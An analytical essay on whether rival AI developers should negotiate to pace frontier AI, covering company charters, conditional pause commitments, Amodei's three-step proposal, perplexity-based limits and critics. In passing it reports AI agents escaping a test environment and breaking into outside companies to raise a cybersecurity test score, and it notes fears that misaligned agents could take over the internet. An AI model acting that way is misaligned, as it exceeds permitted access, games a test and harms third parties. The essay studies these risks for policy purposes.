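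The table counts only the developer's gain, but the developer owes the search for a deal to everyone it endangers. At a 10% risk, someone who didn't mind which company won would gain 0.08 from a deal, compared with the developer's 0.06. By that measure, a third attempt would be narrowly worthwhile.

A reasonable rule would therefore be to stop searching for a deal only when the developer has evidence of the kind in the table of six questions, including an independent reviewer's agreement, and the downsides of another attempt outweigh its likely benefits for everyone affected. This rule is an inference from the arguments above, and people will disagree about the numbers that go into it. The developer should still leave its conditional offer open after it stops searching, because doing so has very little downside and a rival may change its mind.

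The search for a deal should resume if some conditions change. The table shows how much more an attempt is worth if the estimated risk rises from 10% to 30%. Cheaper inspections or better terms could make a longer pause possible. In Gan's model, the limit rises from 18.9 months to 25.5 if the follower commits to matching the leader's safety research. A new government might be willing to enforce a deal that the last one ignored. The game Abraham and colleagues describe would also change if coming second turned out better than coming first.

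Opinions may change too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* expects beliefs about AI risk to converge as the dangers become clearer, and proposes surveying American and Chinese experts to find out where they already agree. A rival's refusal in 2026 may therefore not predict what it would accept in 2027.

A developer could also decide in advance when it will look again, for example before each major training run.

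## Have AI developers looked for a deal?

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The company was worried about a race that left too little time for safety. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

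This applies when a rival is ahead and careful, whether or not the rival has promised anything, so it differs from the conditional commitments described earlier. In the worked example, suppose the rival can take its time and build a careful system with a 2% risk if the developer drops out. Dropping out is then better than racing on level terms if the developer values the rival's safe win at more than about 0.85. For a developer with only a one in five chance of winning, the threshold is about 0.69. If the rival would hurry anyway, dropping out makes sense only for a developer that would prefer the rival to win, so the choice depends heavily on whether the rival really is safety-conscious.

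The Charter leaves that judgement to OpenAI, and it is no longer clear that the promise holds. In April 2026 the company's chief executive published five new principles, in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), that don't include it. He expects instead that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, but the Charter was still on the company's website, with the promise in it, after the new principles appeared.

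Altman writes in his principles that OpenAI must be ready to change its positions as it learns more, and that it is a much larger force in the world than it used to be. In a blog post quoted by Euronews, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the only solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. His argument is a reason not to help any single project win, however careful it is.

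### Promises with rivals in mind

Developers have also reserved the right to become less careful if their rivals do. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it could adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic put a similar clause in its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing that it would add little to the total risk in that situation. It said that if it used the clause, it would also press the American government to regulate.

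Anthropic makes the same argument about added risk as in the worked example, where a developer that raced against a racing rival added only 0.8 percentage points of risk. The argument has the same weakness, since every developer can use it at once. A clause like this might still deter a rival that would rather not start a race. But the rival learns only what will happen if it cuts its safeguards, and gets nothing in return for strengthening them.

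In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead wouldn't help anyone. The worked example supports him if rivals are certain to race, because holding back then scores 0.503 and racing scores 0.675. That is a good reason to make the promises conditional, but not to stop making them.

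### From Davos to the employees' petition

At Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had already hinted that they would pause if every competitor did. Both spoke favourably of such a pause, but neither proposed terms.

On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. It disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Its conditions were those described in the previous section, and it did not promise to stop at any particular date or level of capability.

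On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. He later said that developers might have to pace AI development so that society had time to adapt.

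That month, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios reports more than 1,200 signatories, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134.

Employees can't bind their companies, but a petition can correct mistaken beliefs about what people at rival laboratories want. Kavka's imaginary nation retaliated because each citizen wrongly thought the others wanted to retaliate, and a public list of names would have helped them. Some of the laboratories' executives were sympathetic too. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

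### Amodei's three steps

Amodei made a more detailed proposal on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had two new reasons for wanting to slow down. AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face incident suggested what a badly aligned group of agents might do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

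He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believed that even one or two extra years, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies could keep training models but would take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

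| Step | What would happen | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators get lasting access to a company, much like its employees | None for Anthropic, which committed itself at once and asked governments to require the same of others |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Other companies take part, and governments support the steps that are legally difficult |
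| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | The parties can deal with the difficulty of verifying compliance |

Anthropic's one unconditional promise was therefore about openness rather than speed. The promise still matters for a deal, because evaluators inside a laboratory could provide the early warning that pacing depends on in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Amodei calls this step the key to verifying any pacing commitment and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. But the evaluators would have to report on a company's progress as well as its safety practices for rivals to rely on them.

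For the third step, he suggested starting with what governments would most easily accept. Huamani and Chan describe his levels of agreement, the most feasible of which is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. It would be harder to get rival governments to agree to test models before release, and harder still to get them to agree on a speed limit for self-improving AI. Amodei argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The comparison works best if both sides slow down by similar amounts and can see each other doing it. A few months could matter a great deal if self-improving AI turned a small lead into a large one.

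### What his rivals agreed to

Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours, though mostly just that AI should slow down. Altman went furthest. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also welcomed federal safety standards and said his company didn't need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

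Altman's reply is some evidence about how a rival responds to restraint. Anthropic moved first, without making its promise depend on anyone else, and OpenAI promised to match it within days. But letting evaluators in doesn't slow a company down much, so we can't infer much from this about whether OpenAI would match a delay that might lose it the lead. Martin thinks each company saw the situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma and wouldn't slow down without some assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage. That description fits a stag hunt equally well, as did the one in the earlier Axios report.

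### Obstacles to an agreement

The White House was an obstacle from the start. Huamani and Chan report that President Trump resisted the idea of slowing down, and Bessent said the United States "can't pause" only days before Amodei's essay. An administration that thinks slowing down means losing to China will be reluctant to enforce a slowdown, even if the companies ask for one.

The companies also have a lot of money at stake. Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the leaders' statements, and cites a projection that AI spending could reach 2.5% of American GDP in the following year. A slowdown would therefore affect far more than the laboratories, which could make a government hesitate to impose one. It also gives executives a reason to call for restraint in general terms without giving a date or a number.

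Antitrust law is a more specific problem, because courts are suspicious when competitors agree to hold back their products, which normally hurts customers. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult, and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

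The lawsuit makes a private conversation between two chief executives look riskier, whatever its outcome. Altman is right that a company can do a lot without an exemption, since it can delay its own model or let evaluators in. It runs into difficulty when it offers to delay on the condition that a competitor does the same, which is the offer most likely to end a race. A government could help by hosting the talks or by saying in advance what companies may discuss.

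An agreement among the four American companies would also leave out Chinese developers and anyone working with open-weight models, which people can download and modify. Axios reports that open-weight models are catching up with the leading ones and putting advanced capabilities beyond any one government's control. The first agreement doesn't have to include the developers of these models, but they limit how long it can last.

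China hasn't accepted a slowdown, but its government has been willing to discuss narrower measures. Amodei mentions a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September after a Chinese state visit. The hotline and the "joint guardrails" that Trump described in November give the two governments a starting point. A hotline could help them avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither measure limits how fast anyone builds AI.

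### Government deadlines and voluntary delays

On 29 September the White House and leading AI companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary commitments described in the previous section. Amodei notes that it recommends that the whole industry take steps similar to embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The Accord could therefore provide some of the inspectors a deal would need, though it doesn't set the pace of development.

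On 30 November both Anthropic and OpenAI went further. Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and a rule for pacing frontier development. He still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. But he added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded it couldn't build AI safely.

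Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, describes two steps that Anthropic took on its own. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

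Steps like these can be in a developer's own interest. In the worked example, suppose a short delay cuts the risk posed by a developer's own hurried system from 10% to 8%, while the rival keeps racing. The delay is then worthwhile as long as it lowers the developer's chance of winning by less than about two percentage points. Anthropic might also wait much longer if other developers did the same. The period it waits alone is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days Amodei has proposed.

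OpenAI says it has delayed work too, pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A pause like that could provide good evidence about rivals if outsiders could see whether any of them slowed down in response.

### A limit without a number

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to say the same.

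The week before, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed tracking progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, on a geometric average, has a perplexity of ten, and lower scores are better. Developers would promise not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This is very close to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms keep the capability frontier level with a safety threshold.

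Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. Rivals find an offer easier to believe when the developer making it gives something up.

However, Constantin points out that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Without those details, a competitor can agree with the whole proposal and keep working at full speed.

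Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own figures for pretraining loss, another way of expressing perplexity, and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he thought a limit based on loss alone would have serious drawbacks. Pretraining loss measures a model after the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which rewards for good results teach the model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

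That second stage can make a large difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so a limit on pretraining loss would not have prevented it. Such a limit could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Developers could also look for better training methods while the limit was in place, then advance very quickly once it was loosened.

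Developers could cheat on the measure as well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. They still think a limit on perplexity would be good, though not as good as some other proposals, and could be part of a better system. A perplexity score is at least harder to dispute than a company's own argument that its model is safe.

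Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes other things to measure: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The company has published its own figures and plans to let embedded evaluators monitor them. These measures are closer to what people fear about self-improvement, and a developer would find it harder to satisfy all of them while secretly racing. But rivals could take longer to negotiate an agreement that includes more measures.

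### Are the companies protecting themselves?

Many critics doubt that the leading companies want anyone else to slow them down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei wrote his essay, and was preparing to sell shares on the strength of a possible $30 trillion market. Trent (2026) is harsher in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, which argues that pacing the frontier protects established companies from competitors and that Anthropic uses existential risk as marketing.

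Whether pacing would protect the leaders depends on the rule. If every company may improve only at a certain rate, the leader stays ahead. Expensive audits also burden small companies more than large ones. A fixed ceiling on capability has nearly the opposite effect, because it stops the leader first and lets everyone else catch up. OpenAI proposes ceilings, so the charge of protecting the leaders applies less to its proposal than to a limit on the rate of improvement. For anyone worried about the companies' motives, it therefore matters which rule they support once specific numbers are attached.

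Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents. Even so, a company that wants its rivals to accept binding rules makes its own offer less believable if it fights such rules elsewhere.

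Some of the strongest criticism has come from people who take the danger at least as seriously as the companies do. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce the risks of AI, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

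Amodei writes that a leading company has more power to pull its competitors towards better practices, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies its approach, and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of safety. The critics' argument doesn't require him to be insincere, because the companies will all keep racing if each sincerely thinks it should be in front.

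### What remains to be done

By early December 2026 the developers had made some progress on every question in the previous section's list, except perhaps the last.

| Question | Progress so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Would rivals stop? | Four companies' leaders support a slower pace, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic on evaluators | Evidence that a rival would match a costly delay |
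| Has anyone made a specific offer? | OpenAI proposed a measure and a general rule for raising limits | A first limit, someone to check it, and a penalty |
| Have they tried smaller deals? | Both companies support embedded evaluators, and Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models to improve later ones | A shared limit on pace, even a short one |
| Could someone enforce a deal? | The Accord sets deadlines for audits and internal controls | A law or contract that binds the companies to slow down |
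| How much of a lead could they spend? | Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks | A plan for how much longer each company could wait |
| Has someone without a stake reviewed the conclusion? | Outside evaluators are examining models and safety practices | A review of the case for continuing to race |

This is much more than a developer could have pointed to a year earlier, and it is now hard to argue that rivals would never consider a deal. But they might still not accept one. The companies have agreed most readily to the measures that slow them down least, and nobody can tell from that whether they would give up something important if a competitor asked them to.

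The first limit may be the easiest gap to fill. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss in different ways, so setting one number for both would be difficult. But each has published its own curve, and could name a point on that curve that it wouldn't pass if the other company made a similar promise.
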